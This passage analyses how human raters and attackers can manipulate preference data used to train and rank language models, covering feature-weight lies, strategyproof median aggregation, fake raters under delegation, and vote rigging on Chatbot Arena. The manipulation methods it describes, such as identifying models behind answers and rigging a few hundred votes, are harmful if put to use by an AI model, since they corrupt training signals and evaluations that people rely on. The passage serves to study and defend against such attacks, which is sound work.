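Their example has two raters and two features. The first rater cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the second rater cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Answer A has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer B has (3/4, 0). Both raters score A at 1/2. The first scores B at 3/4 and the second scores it at 0, so B averages 3/8 and A wins.

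Suppose the first rater labels as if their feature weights were (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature. Their apparent score for A falls to 0, which lowers A's average to 1/4. B's average stays at 3/8, so B wins. The lie raises the first rater's real benefit from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second rater's from 1/2 to 0.

Follower weights change how large the lie has to be. If the first rater has a share w of the votes and reports (1, −x), A's weighted score is 1/2 − wx/2 and B's is 3w/4, so B wins if x is greater than 1/w − 1.5. The table also shows how such a rater would have to label pairs of answers that differ only by one unit in the second feature. An honest rater who doesn't care about that feature would choose at random.

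| First rater's follower weight (w) | Smallest lie (x) | Choices against the second feature | Average value the population loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 92% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 54% | 0.05 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

At equal weights, the rater has to choose against the second feature 62 per cent of the time. If delegation gives the rater 60 per cent of the votes, choosing against it 54 per cent of the time is enough. A developer who knew that the rater was really indifferent would then need about 1,100 such labels to detect the bias reliably, compared with about 130 at equal weights. Delegation therefore makes lies harder to detect, but it also makes this lie less harmful, because the first rater now represents more of the people who would benefit from B.

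A rater's lie can do much more damage when it concerns a feature nobody cares about. In another of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, all raters but one mildly prefer answer A. The remaining rater benefits slightly from B, which has a lot of some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points. By pretending to care strongly about bullet points, that rater can make B win and reduce the average benefit to almost nothing. This is a worst case, in which the other raters' individual preferences are so weak that one false claim of a strong preference outweighs them all.

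### The price of removing the incentive to lie

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with n raters may achieve as little as 1/n of the best possible average value, or 20 per cent with five raters.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a strategyproof rule for three or more options must either let one fixed person decide or always choose between the same two options. A rule that uses chance can also pick at random among such rules. Suppose one answer is worth 1 to the person who decides and nothing to everyone else, while a second answer is worth almost 1 to all n people. The rule picks the first answer, for a total value of 1, when the second would have given nearly n. A rule that considers only two fixed options does even worse if everyone dislikes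 both.

The theorem doesn't apply when preferences have enough structure, which is why the median is strategyproof on a line. Kleine Buening and colleagues get similar structure by assuming that training can raise or lower each feature of the model's answers without affecting the others. Their method estimates each rater's feature weights with a Bradley–Terry fit, then takes the median weight for each feature across raters. The estimates are uncertain because they come from a limited number of labels, so the method allows a margin of error around each one and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

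If the estimates were exact, only the sign of each median would matter. The trained model would include as much of a feature as possible when the median is positive and as little as possible when it is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so a rater who likes a feature could not change the result by exaggerating how much they like it.

The assumption is strong, and even the two-answer example violates it, because replacing A with B adds some of the first feature and removes all of the second. Suppose three raters with feature weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0.6) judge those answers. The median weights are 1 and 0.6, so A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.75. If the first rater falsely reports (2, 0), the first median rises to 2 and B, which that rater prefers, wins by 1.5 to 1.3. Real answers have many such trade-offs, for instance between caution and detail.

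When the weights are estimated, errors can flip the sign of a median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. If each rater supplies k labels and answers have d features, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/k), so quadrupling the number of labels halves it. The bound also depends on how well each rater's comparisons cover the range of models that training could produce.

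The average value falls short of the best possible by at most order √(d/n) + n√(d/k). The second term grows with the number of raters, n, unless each rater also supplies many more labels, k. With a single feature (d = 1) and ignoring constants, that term is about 3 for HH and 340 for PRISM. If scores are around 1 in size, a bound this large guarantees nothing, though the method may do better in practice.

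The first term has a different weakness. The proof assumes that the median and the average of the raters' feature weights converge when there are many raters, which is true if opinion is symmetric but not if it is skewed. Suppose 80 per cent of raters give mentions of Pell Grants a weight of −0.1 and 20 per cent give them a weight of 1. The average is 0.12, so mentioning the grants is best overall, but the median is −0.1, so the method would leave them out however many raters it had. Using the median to discount exaggerated preferences also discounts preferences that really are strong.

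Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the raters represent the population, so their bounds don't cover people who supply no labels. A developer could include these people by taking a weighted median, but this would preserve the incentive to be honest only if raters could not influence their own weights. Post-stratification by verified census groups meets that condition, while nearest-proxy delegation fails it because raters' answers determine who delegates to them, and therefore how much weight they get.

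### Fake raters and fake followers

One person can vote online under many fake identities. Meir and colleagues ask how many fake identities a voting rule can withstand when the options lie on a line and the rule adds extra votes for the status quo. The rule must prevent fake votes from pushing the result past what honest people want, while still letting honest people reach any result they all agree on.

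Without delegation, whether both requirements can hold depends on how many honest people are absent. If absence can follow any pattern, three times the share of fakes plus twice the share of absent people must be below 1. With 10 per cent fakes, this means fewer than 35 per cent of people can be absent. If absence is random, the limit is 70 per cent. In most rating projects, far more than 70 per cent of the population is absent.

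With delegation, the share of absent people no longer matters. If the active honest raters are a random sample and fakes make up less than a third of the population, the rule almost always meets both requirements. The limit is a third because the rule adds one vote for the status quo for every possible fake, and honest people have to outnumber the fakes and the added votes combined.

Suppose 1,000 honest raters represent a million people and an attacker adds 2,000 fake raters. With equal votes, the fake raters have a two-thirds majority and decide the median. Under delegation, they add only 0.2 per cent to the population, so the overall median hardly moves, and a fake rater can win only if its position is close to that median. An attacker would need to create hundreds of thousands of fake followers to do serious harm.

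This protection applies to positions on a line. On many yes/no questions, followers who usually side with the majority choose the most conventional rater, and an attacker can easily pose as one. A single fake rater could collect more than half the votes by giving the majority's answer to every question used to match followers with raters. The attacker may be able to find those answers in published polls. They could then label every new prompt as they liked. Developers could make this harder by having raters label all the prompts first, then picking some at random for the matching. Raters would not know which labels attract followers, so dishonest raters would risk losing followers.

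### Evidence from leaderboards and paid work

Most of the evidence on manipulation comes from public leaderboards, where outsiders can study the votes. The best known is Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena), where visitors compare two answers without seeing which models wrote them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95 per cent of the time. In the paper's simulations, about 1,000 dishonest votes were enough to change the rankings.

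*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to show that a few hundred rigged ones could raise a chosen model's rank. The attacker could use votes on pairs that did not include that model, because a Bradley–Terry fit links all the scores. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that models could move by up to five places if a tenth of votes were careless or hostile. These studies show how little effort an attack would take, but not how often anyone attempts one.

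Among paid workers, saving effort is a better-documented problem than deliberate manipulation. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of crowdworkers used a language model to complete a summarising task. If raters did this with preference labels, they would report the language model's preferences as their own, and any votes delegated to them would count towards those preferences too. No published study appears to show paid raters lying to steer a reward model. Outsiders could hardly detect such lying in a dataset like HH, which does not separate labels by rater.

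### Other ways to encourage honest labels

One remedy from economics is to charge people for the harm their reports cause others. In the two-rater example, the first rater gains 1/4 by lying and the second loses 1/2, so a charge of 1/2 would make the lie unprofitable. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals from 2024 that apply this principle to language models, but consider payments impractical in many settings. Raters normally expect to be paid for their work, and a developer would have to know the harm in monetary terms.

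Bonuses are easier to introduce. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that assesses samples of its raters' preference labels and pays a bonus for good work, and shows that this can benefit both the company and its raters. The scheme works better against laziness than against deliberate steering, since a rater with a strong interest in the result may be willing to give up the bonus.

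A developer can also adjust raters' influence over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that collects labels in rounds, identifies the most accurate rater, and changes the raters' weights to give them an incentive to report honestly. This suits questions with right answers, but where people want different things, the method could treat an unusual preference as an inaccurate report.

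Other researchers train the aggregation rule to resist lies. An and Du describe a 2026 system by Li, Shah and Giusti in which a simulated attacker alters votes to change an election's result while a neural network learns to keep the result good despite the changes. In a related technique, designers of automated auctions search for each bidder's most profitable lie and penalise the rule for allowing it.

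These methods depend on a search for profitable lies. An and Du report that the search often misses the most profitable ones, so a rule can look safe in training and still fail when a rater finds a better lie. They also point out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to trained rules, and they list resistance to coalitions as an open problem. Delegation makes coalitions easier to form, because a few proxies who agree to lie together may already control most of the votes.
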